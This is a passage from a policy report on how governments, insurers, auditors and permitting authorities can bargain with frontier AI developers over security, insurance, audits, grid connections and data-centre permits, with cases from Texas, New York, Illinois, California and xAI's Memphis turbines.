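Protection is very hard for a developer to replace, but it gives the state less bargaining power than this would normally imply, because the state would also suffer if an attack succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign intelligence service will steal a model unless American agencies help to stop it. The theft would cost the developer $10 billion in lost sales and the United States $15 billion in lost military and economic advantage. Under Nash's equal split, the developer's payment is (10 − 15) / 2 = −$2.5 billion, so the government would have to contribute $2.5 billion to the developer's security on top of providing the help. The public investment that Gekker and colleagues recommend follows the same logic.

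Nobody knows the real losses, and for an ordinary model the developer might well lose more than the state. But the more important a model is to national security, the harder it is to believe that the government would leave it exposed. A developer that knows this may spend too little on security and rely on the state to make up the difference.

Some kinds of protection are also difficult to deny to a single company. Air defences for a city protect the data centres in it, and a navy that keeps a strait open keeps it open for every ship carrying chips. Police could respond slowly to one company's calls, but a fire or an explosion at a data centre would endanger its neighbours too.

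The UAE had a strong reason to protect the campus, because its plan to earn money from something other than oil depends on companies being willing to put chips there. It responded to the attacks by planning more protection. By contrast, the United States had already won large concessions from the UAE by controlling exports of advanced chips. In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres.

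Washington could more credibly refuse to defend an American company's data centre abroad than one at home, especially if the company had ignored official warnings about the location. Washington would lose less from an attack there and could blame the company for its choice. But the host country would still have its own reasons to defend the site.

### Attaching conditions to extra help

A government has more bargaining power when a developer wants more than ordinary protection. It can withhold classified warnings, security clearances or wider powers for guards while still giving the site ordinary protection, and it often has a good reason to do so. For example, officials can't responsibly give secrets to people they haven't vetted.

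The United States already works this way with roughly 10,000 companies that handle classified information. To join the programme, a company must have its senior managers cleared, secure its premises to a government standard, accept inspections and limit the influence of foreign owners. These conditions would be awkward for frontier AI developers, which have foreign shareholders and employ many researchers born abroad. If the same rules applied to everyone with access to model weights, a developer might lose some of its best staff.

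In exchange for help, a government could also ask for prompt reports of attempted thefts, or require the developer to keep its most capable models at approved sites within the country. Through inspections, officials would learn more about what developers are building and how much computing power they have. Such conditions are easier to defend than a demand about how the military may use a model, because they make the protection work better. American courts also limit what the government can demand in return for a benefit. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make American groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS.

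A developer may decide that the help isn't worth the conditions. A model on a network with no outside connections can't serve customers over the internet, and strict controls slow down research. A company that accepted these conditions alone could fall behind its competitors, even if all of them would prefer to be more secure. To get SL5 across the industry, a government would probably have to impose the same rules on every frontier developer, or make them a condition of something developers need more than help with security, such as permission to sell.

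A government can get a secure design most cheaply if it sets such rules while a developer is still planning its next data centre. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on buildings and chips because developers have to plan these years ahead and can't add the necessary protection at short notice. If the government waits until the building is full of chips, the developer can fairly say that the changes would take years, and may ask the government to pay for them.

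## Insurance and private auditing

An insurer can also demand better security from a developer, for example by refusing to cover a data centre until the owner improves its fire protection or limits who may enter the server rooms. If a lender or a large customer insists on insurance, the developer must meet the insurer's demands or lose the loan or the contract. Some scholars and companies hope insurers and private auditors could do much of the regulating that governments would otherwise have to do.

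### How an insurer sets rules

In the 1860s, steam boilers often exploded in American factories. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began insuring boilers in 1866 and sent engineers to inspect them. Owners who ignored the engineers' advice could lose their insurance.

An insurer also influences its customers through the price. Let p be the chance of a loss in a given year and L its size. The insurer must also keep capital C in reserve for bad years, on which its investors want an extra return r, and it has running costs E. The premium is then roughly

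pL + rC + E.

Suppose a hypothetical developer has a 2% chance each year of a $100 million loss, so the expected loss, pL, is $2 million. The insurer holds $20 million in reserve and needs an extra 5% return on it, which adds $1 million to the premium. Administration adds $0.5 million, bringing the premium to $3.5 million. If a monitoring system costing $400,000 a year halves the chance of a loss, the premium falls to $2.5 million, and the developer saves $600,000 a year after paying for the system. Going without the system would cost the developer $1 million a year in extra premium, even though no official has ordered it to install one.

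Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do much less to prevent losses than theory predicts. An insurer that pays to discover safer practices can't easily stop its competitors from benefiting.

### Why frontier AI is hard to insure

An insurer needs records of past losses to calculate p and L, but EconoFact notes that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents. Lawsuits are providing some data. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), found that AI-related suits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025. Patent and copyright claims made up almost a quarter of the cases. These records may help an insurer price a copyright policy, but they are little help in estimating the chance that a model helps someone make a biological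 weapon. Developers also replace their models every few months, so even good data soon go out of date.

Insurers also need losses that don't all happen at once. Suppose an insurer sells the policy above to 1,000 companies whose losses are independent. It should expect about 20 losses a year, and no more than about 29 in 95% of years. Its $3.5 billion of premiums would cover the $2.9 billion cost of 29 losses and its $0.5 billion of running costs.

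Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and a fault in it harms them all at once. Each company's chance of a loss is still 2% a year, but in one year out of 50 the insurer owes $100 billion. Its premiums and its $20 billion of capital would fall far short of that. If it held the full $100 billion in reserve, it would have to raise each premium to $7.5 million. Insuring the developers themselves is no easier, because there are too few of them for one company's premiums to pay for another's disaster.

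Finally, the insurer has to check that its customer takes the precautions it promised. An inspector can test a sprinkler, or confirm that only certain employees can open the files containing model weights. It is much harder to establish that a new model will behave safely in situations nobody has tested.

### Exclusions and specialist policies

Insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026, Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three exclusions for general liability insurance. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to injury and damage caused by products and completed work. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out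 New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code. That definition covers nearly everything a frontier developer sells.

Insurers can choose whether to use these forms, and in many states they must file them with the insurance regulator first. In July, one of the forms' authors told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would hold back for fear of losing customers, or would cover AI for an extra premium. Berkley, an American insurer, has a much wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It applies to almost any use or development of AI, and even to a failure to notice that someone else's material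 was AI-generated.

These exclusions can also affect developers indirectly. A hospital that loses its cover for AI errors may ask the developer to pay for them in the insurer's place.

Specialist insurers are trying to fill the gap. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance with a certification standard called AIUC-1. To qualify, a company must have its AI agents tested repeatedly for problems such as data leaks and harmful output. The start-up has advertised cover of up to $50 million. Armilla, a Canadian firm that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, has offered up to about $25 million. These firms act as private regulators, but mainly for businesses that build products on frontier models, and their coverage limits are far too low for the developers of those models.

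National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares AI insurance with the history of cyber insurance. Ordinary policies at first covered cyberattacks without mentioning them, then insurers excluded them, and eventually a separate market developed. The same may happen with AI, but a market for routine losses could grow quickly without ever covering catastrophic ones.

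### What the developers hold

In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had insurance cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. Another source put the figure significantly lower, but everyone the Financial Times spoke to agreed that it fell far short of the possible losses (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits*, 2025). OpenAI faced copyright claims from authors and The New York Times that could reach billions of dollars, and a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide (Semafor, *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims*, 2025). An executive at Aon, OpenAI's insurance broker, said that insurers lacked "enough capacity" for companies that provide models (Carrier Management, 2025). All these accounts rely on the Financial Times story, and OpenAI may have bought more cover since.

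Anthropic used some of its own money for its $1.5 billion settlement with authors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. In its October 2026 prospectus, the company acknowledged that it may not have enough insurance for claims over its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident. Companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, but Aon's executive had said much the same a year earlier.

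A developer can instead insure itself. OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to insure its own risks. The business pays premiums to the captive, which keeps the money for claims and can buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers). A captive is useful for losses that are large but survivable. But it doesn't spread the risk among other companies, and it needs a licence from a government such as Vermont's or Bermuda's.

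Anthropic could absorb most ordinary claims without a captive insurer. Its cash and short-term investments in June 2026 were nearly ninety times its settlement with the authors, but much of that money has other uses. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi puts the company's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, well above the $637 billion Kahawatungu counted. A disaster that cost more than Anthropic could pay would bankrupt it, and the victims or taxpayers would bear the remaining losses.

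### War and the limits of reinsurance

Most property and liability policies exclude war, because a war can damage many insured buildings at once and nobody can estimate its probability from past claims. Specialist insurers sell separate war cover, but they set strict limits and can often cancel it at short notice. War cover is therefore likely to be expensive or unavailable in places where a developer fears an attack.

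Cyberattacks are harder to classify as acts of war. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion after the 2017 NotPetya attack, which the American and British governments blamed on Russia. Its insurers refused to pay, citing war exclusions. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the parties later settled. Also in 2023, Lloyd's began requiring stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. In one set of model clauses from the Lloyd's market, the main evidence of who was responsible is the view of the government of the country where the damaged computers are. Under such clauses, a government could cause a developer to lose its insurance payment by blaming an attack on another state.

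A spy who copies model weights might not trigger such an exclusion, but the policy would probably still pay little. Cyber insurance usually covers the cost of responding to an attack but often not the lost value of trade secrets, which would be most of the developer's loss.

Reinsurance lets insurers spread large losses around the world, but its capacity is also limited. Aon put reinsurers' total capital at somewhat over $700 billion in 2025. That money has to cover hurricanes, earthquakes and everything else they insure, so they can risk only a small part of it on AI.

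The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers more than $30 billion, and reinsurers then largely stopped covering terrorism. Insurers therefore began to exclude it from their policies. Some property owners struggled to get loans, and Congress intervened the following year.

### Public backstops for nuclear accidents and terrorism

The United States has two main models for a public backstop, a government promise to pay losses above what private insurers will cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers nuclear accidents, and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) covers terrorism.

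| | Nuclear accidents (Price-Anderson) | Terrorism (TRIA) |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | $500 million of private insurance for each large power plant site | Each insurer pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines covered |
| Second layer | Up to about $166 million for every covered reactor, paid by all reactor owners | The government pays 80% of further losses and the insurer 20% |
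| Overall limit | About $16.3 billion per accident | $100 billion a year |
| Above the limit | Congress decides what to do | Congress decides what to do |
| Latest renewal runs until | 2065 | 2027 |

Under TRIA, an insurer with $2 billion of relevant premiums would pay the first $400 million of its losses. If an attack cost it $1.4 billion, the government would pay $800 million, which is 80% of the rest. The programme pays only when the industry's losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year. The government has never had to pay a claim, but if it did, it could recover some or all of the money through a surcharge on policyholders. TRIA covers losses in the United States and excludes most losses in a declared war, so it would not have helped owners of data centres in the Gulf.

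Price-Anderson originally included $500 million of federal money for each accident. For commercial plants, reactor owners' payments have since replaced that money, and the government's main contribution is a legal limit on what the owners can owe, now $16.3 billion. Without the limit, they could owe many times more after a serious accident. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ¥23 trillion, or about $150 billion, though that includes dismantling the plant. Anthropic alone had about eight times as much cash as the Price-Anderson scheme could pay.

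Each owner of a US nuclear plant can be charged for an accident at another company's plant, so owners have a reason to care about one another's safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. AI developers are not charged for one another's accidents, and a disaster at one might even win customers for the others.

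Neither scheme would cover an ordinary accident caused by a malfunctioning model. A new backstop for AI would have to define such accidents and specify who pays when a customer has modified the model.

### What a government can ask for a guarantee

Both laws attach conditions to the government's help. A nuclear operator can't get a licence without insurance, and after a serious accident it has to give up some of its legal defences against victims' claims. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to their business customers. A government that guaranteed developers against the largest losses could similarly require outside audits, stronger protection for model weights or contributions to a shared fund.

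The bargaining formula gives a rough estimate of how much the state could ask for in return for a guarantee. Suppose hospitals and power companies won't buy a developer's model unless someone covers disaster losses above $1 billion, and that losing these customers would cost the developer $6 billion. Without a deal, the state would lose $2 billion in taxes and better services but avoid the guarantee's expected cost of $1 billion, for a net loss of $1 billion. Under the equal split, the developer would accept conditions worth (6 − 1) / 2 = $2.5 billion to the state.

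The government can demand much less in return for a guarantee if everyone expects it to pay after a disaster anyway. Customers would then buy the model without a formal guarantee, and the developer would have little reason to accept the conditions attached to one. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might "backstop" loans for its data centres. After criticism, OpenAI said it wanted no such guarantee, and the White House adviser David Sacks said there would be no federal bailout because other companies could replace one that failed. That reason makes a refusal to rescue lenders believable, but the government would find it much harder to refuse help to thousands of injured citizens.

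A developer can also go without insurance, since it doesn't need a licence that requires it, as a nuclear operator does. If a government wants insurers to discipline developers, it will probably have to make insurance compulsory and cover the losses that insurers won't. Insurance would then give the state more influence over developers, at least for the largest risks.

### Licensed private regulators

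The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete for customers by finding cheaper or less intrusive ways to meet the targets. Officials would check the regulators' results and could fine them or revoke their licences.

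Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that a private regulator could pay higher salaries and change its methods more quickly. They recognise that private regulators might compete by being lenient, and they rely on government oversight to prevent this. Clark's company would be a customer of these regulators, so it has a direct interest in how they work.

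The proposal suits harms that happen often enough to measure. A government could compare how many people lost money to fraud under two regulators, but it would learn much less from comparing their records on rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the annual chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and a lax one lets it rise to 1%. The lax regulator would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. Its record would then look as good as the strict one's, and it would probably have charged less. Officials would have to examine regulators' methods instead of their results, which requires much of the expertise the proposal is meant to save them from acquiring.

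### What California and Illinois enacted

Two states passed laws on private AI audits in 2026, but neither adopted the whole proposal. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July, and California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | The state recognises expert auditors | Auditors must register and meet independence rules | Large frontier developers must have an annual audit |
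| Main date | Selection criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Audits begin on 1 January 2028 |
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | No | No | Yes |
| Who pays the auditor? | Usually the company it assesses | Usually the company it audits | The developer |

SB 813 is the closest to Hadfield and Clark's idea. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent assessment of AI, as the bill's source. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version with a new state commission and a separate "advanced safety standard", neither of which is in the final law. The enacted text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs an existing state agency to choose "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risk, but no developer has to hire one.

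Developers gain little by volunteering for an audit. If someone sues a developer for harm, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The first version of the bill, in 2025, offered certified companies a much stronger legal defence. According to GovBuddy, the private organisations must send California annual reports on their methods, but the law doesn't require them to hand over their findings on individual companies. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework "voluntary" and "flexible".

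From 2029, California's AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits of the controls that companies need to comply with the state's AI law to register with the state. Auditors can't review their own work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous year, was responsible for the systems under review. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also shows that the legislature weakened a rule against auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier version applied for twelve months after the audit, but the final text applies only during it. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead.

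Of the two states, only Illinois requires developers to submit to an audit. California's legislature added a similar duty to its 2025 frontier AI bill but removed it before passage, according to CSIS. Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict note-taking.

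The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has published a safety framework and followed it. The law lists the topics that the framework must cover, but the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. A developer could therefore pass the audit by making modest commitments and keeping them. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish it and send a copy to two state offices, but may redact trade secrets and security details from both the published version and the copies.

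The penalties are also small. The law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in $3 million of revenue about every 36 minutes, on average, in the first nine months of 2026. Bad publicity or a lawsuit that quotes the audit could cost a developer more than the penalties. If Congress passes an equivalent federal law, a developer may also be able to meet Illinois's requirements by complying with that law.

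### When companies pay their own auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, suggests that this payment arrangement matters a great deal. Factories there hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to test an alternative over two years. They assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat a sample of the measurements.

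Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but independent measurements found that 59% did. The new arrangement made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment method.

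Competition between auditors can make the problem worse. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett and colleagues, examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and drivers whose cars failed were more likely to go elsewhere next time. Bond ratings show a similar effect. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings from the 1970s. Moody's already charged the companies issuing the bonds, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until it switched to charging issuers, and then the difference disappeared.

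Auditors of frontier AI may face more pressure to please clients than New York's garages do, because they have few potential customers. If an auditor has five clients of equal size, offending one puts a fifth of its revenue at risk. Illinois forbids tying an auditor's pay to the audit's results, but a developer can still choose a different auditor the next year. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also relies on outside auditors, so the same problem could arise nationally.

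Private auditing could free developers from closer supervision. A developer with a favourable report can argue that officials don't need to inspect the company themselves, and in California it can show the report to a jury. But auditing can also help a state with little money for AI specialists to supervise developers. Illinois will get a signed assessment of each developer's internal controls without having to hire or pay the experts, and its attorney general can use that assessment to decide where to investigate.

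The nuclear industry's experience supports the second view. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees credits the industry's institute with improving safety, but finds that its influence depended partly on the government regulator. A plant owner that ignored the institute risked trouble with the regulator, which could shut the plant. Illinois can only threaten modest fines for a bad audit, so its auditors will have less authority. Its legislature could make them more independent by assigning them to developers and paying them from a levy on the industry, as the Gujarat experiment did with its central fund. That would cost the state very little, and developers would find it hard to justify choosing their own auditors.

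## Land, grid connections and permits

A county board can prevent a developer from building a data centre, whereas Illinois can fine the same developer a few million dollars after a bad safety audit. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for chips and other computing equipment, $2.2 billion for buildings, and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. The campus would use as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, and in many places that much power is much harder to find than land.

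### From site to switch-on

A developer usually begins by buying an option on land, often through a company with an unfamiliar name so that the owners don't raise the price. The developer then needs approvals from several authorities, though it can apply for some at the same time. The times below are rough figures for the United States.

| Step | Who can refuse | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City council or county board | Months, or more than a year if residents fight it |
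| Environmental review | A state agency, or a federal one if the project needs federal land, money or permits | Federal law allows one year for a short review and two for a full one |
| Water | Local utility, sometimes a state agency | Months |
| Air permit | State or local air regulator | Months for a small source of pollution, up to a year for a major one |
| Grid study and connection agreement | Utility and grid operator | One year to several |
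| Electricity tariff | State utility commission | Most of a year if the utility needs a new one |

If the zoning already allows data centres, the developer can build "by right", and officials only check its plans against the rules. Otherwise, elected members vote on the project after a public hearing. Even a data centre that takes all its power from the grid normally needs an air permit for its emergency diesel generators.

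The grid connection tends to take longest. Engineers first model whether the existing lines and power plants could carry the extra load, and list any upgrades needed. The connection agreement then sets the amount of power, the date and the developer's share of the cost. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, said that large new data centres might have to wait up to seven years for a connection.

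A utility's tariff sets the price of electricity and, increasingly, a minimum bill. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators decided that large new data centres must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. Requests to the utility AEP Ohio then fell from more than 30 gigawatts to 13, so many of the earlier requests had probably been speculative.

A large energy project can need dozens of approvals, and any one authority can stop it. The law professor James Coleman calls this a "jurisdictional anticommons" in *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem* (2026). If a project needed 20 independent approvals and had a 95% chance of getting each, it would have only a 36% chance of getting them all. Real approvals aren't independent, since an unpopular project is likely to lose several together. Coleman's examples include President Obama, who blocked the Keystone XL oil pipeline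 but failed to build high-speed rail.

### Loudoun County, New York and Texas

Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's largest cluster of data centres. Until March 2025, a company could build one by right on much of the county's industrial land. The county's supervisors then ended that right, so each new project now needs a hearing and a vote. This lets the supervisors bargain over matters such as noise and the distance from houses.

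New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, went further on 14 July 2026, when she issued an executive order pausing state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year while officials write common standards. The order exempts applications that were already complete and data centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, according to National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). Towns can still issue their own permits. According to Mondaq's *New York’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the state legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a 20-megawatt threshold and rules on wages and renewable energy, but Hochul had not signed it.

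The data-centre operator Digital Realty said New York's pause would push investment to other states, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). About three weeks later, Texas, the fastest-growing market, also announced a pause.

On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which covers most of the state. ERCOT stopped Batch Zero, its first group study of large users, and stopped giving data centres and crypto mines of 75 megawatts or more permission to switch on. The halt was most expensive for developers that had finished building. If computing equipment lasts five years, Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus would lose about $1.1 billion in value each year it stood idle.

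National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) identified two likely exceptions to the pause: sites in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, and sites that generate all their own power. A law firm's note, Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), suggested that developers in a hurry consider ways to start operating without ERCOT. But on 21 September Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues the air permits that gas turbines need, to halt permits for data centres as well. As in the invented turbine example, a developer could now be unable to get either a grid connection or permits for its own turbines, because one governor could direct both agencies.

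The environmental agency was issuing permits again by 16 November. The grid pause had not publicly ended by 28 November, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT's reports are due by 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them on 17 December.

Texas could be demanding because far more developers had applied than it could serve, so it would lose little if a few withdrew. In August, ERCOT's queue held requests for 474 gigawatts, while the record peak demand for the whole state was a little over 90. By September, ERCOT had conditionally placed only 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and had excluded 302.2 gigawatts from Batch Zero. Thomas Gleeson, the chair of the state's utility commission, had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

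Texas mainly wants money and information in exchange for a connection. Most large users had to put up $50,000 of security per megawatt to enter Batch Zero, or $10 million for a 200-megawatt campus. A draft standard contract would require them to pay the full cost of their connection facilities and a minimum charge based on the power they reserve. It would also let ERCOT reassign reserved capacity in some cases. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) lists audit questions about finance, power, water, ownership and the effects on neighbours, but none about the AI models that the data centres would train or run.

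### How much opposition has stopped

Two organisations publish running estimates of the projects that local opposition has disrupted. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted 48 projects that opponents blocked or delayed in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and 75 in the first quarter of 2026, according to its own *Q1 2026* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter. The news site Heatmap counts only cancellations that follow sustained local opposition, and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) summarises its results.

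| Period | Estimate by | What it covers | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | 48 projects blocked or delayed | $156bn |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | 75 projects blocked or delayed | $130bn |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 projects blocked or delayed | $68bn |
| January–September 2026 | Heatmap | Projects cancelled | At least $260bn |
| July–September 2026 | Heatmap | Projects cancelled | About $130bn |

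These figures are uncertain. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion, half of Heatmap's figure. Heatmap thinks its own total is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their size and the total omits some projects stalled by the New York and Texas pauses. But a developer that abandons a disputed site may also have lacked money, customers or power, and some of the projects may never have been serious. The totals also cover investment that would have been spread over years, so subtracting them from what the large technology companies plan to spend in 2026 would be misleading.

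A local refusal isn't always final, either. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data centre began weeks after a local vote against it, according to Fortune. The developer had sued the township, which settled. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports that Hill County, Texas, withdrew a one-year ban on data centres in rural areas after a developer sued. A small local government may not be able to afford a long lawsuit, and its legal powers over land are often narrow. Statewide pauses may be harder to defeat in court.

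### Federal permits and federal land

In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits and make federal land available for data centres. The Energy Department picked four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory.

A data centre on private land may need few federal permits, so speeding them up is of limited help. A developer on federal land may avoid local zoning but still needs electricity and usually a state air permit. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to set national rules for connecting large users to interstate power lines. Such rules could weaken state control over connections in much of the country, though not in most of Texas, where ERCOT's grid is largely outside the commission's authority.

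### Power plants at the data centre

A developer that can't wait for the grid can build its own power plant, usually with gas turbines. The price is rarely the main obstacle. In 2025 John Ketchum, the head of the energy company NextEra, put the cost of a new gas plant at about $2,400 per kilowatt, roughly three times the 2022 figure. At that price, a 200-megawatt plant would cost $480 million, which is about 6% of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus and less than half the loss from leaving its equipment idle for a year.

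The wait for some large gas turbines is more than five years, according to an Oak Ridge report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), so a developer that orders one now could wait as long as it would for a grid connection. Smaller turbines, including rented ones on trailers, can arrive much sooner, but they generally burn more gas per unit of electricity.

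A single site also needs spare turbines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre needs ten turbines running at all times, and that each is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. With exactly ten, the site would have full power only 60% of the time. With twelve, it would be short of power for about a week a year. With fourteen, the shortage would fall to about four hours a year, but the developer would have bought 40% more turbines than the ten it needs running. A public grid spreads the cost of spares over many customers. Spare turbines don't help if the gas pipeline fails, so a cautious owner would add batteries, stored fuel or a small grid connection.

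### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI used turbines to open its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, long before the grid could supply all the power it wanted. It brought in turbines without air permits, and local officials treated them as temporary. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted at least 35. In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

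xAI built the power plant for Colossus 2, also in Memphis, just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it considered the plant's turbines exempt from permits because each one sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and a subsidiary under the Clean Air Act, which lets citizens enforce pollution rules in court. The complaint covered at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts. By June the number had risen to 57, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

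Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, and the Justice Department both took xAI's side. In June the department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026) reports the department's argument that the lawsuit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" because xAI's Grok model supports military operations. According to Coleman, the government called Grok one of only three AI models able to support "mission critical operations", and said American forces had used it to choose targets in the war with Iran.

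Coleman explains that the argument was difficult to make because neither Mississippi nor the federal government was prosecuting xAI. The Clean Air Act blocks a citizen's lawsuit if the government is already "diligently prosecuting" the polluter. Without such a prosecution, the Justice Department had to claim a general power to decide that nobody should enforce the law in a particular case.

Judge Debra Brown rejected that claim on 19 October. She let the government take part but found no reading of the Act that would let it end a citizen's lawsuit on its own, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that she also wrote that she did not consider the national security concerns relevant. On 30 October she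 refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI the turbines were exempt, but ruled that a court need not follow that view and that the turbines are not "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

The judge has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. On 6 May the NAACP asked for an emergency order against the pollution (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026), and by early November she had not ruled on that either. On 30 November the government was asking her for permission to appeal (Setty, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, 2026).

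xAI has kept its electricity in the meantime. In August it promised to replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant, a change that could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026) says the company will remove 69 temporary turbines by July 2027. Mississippi approved 41 turbines for the permanent plant in March 2026.

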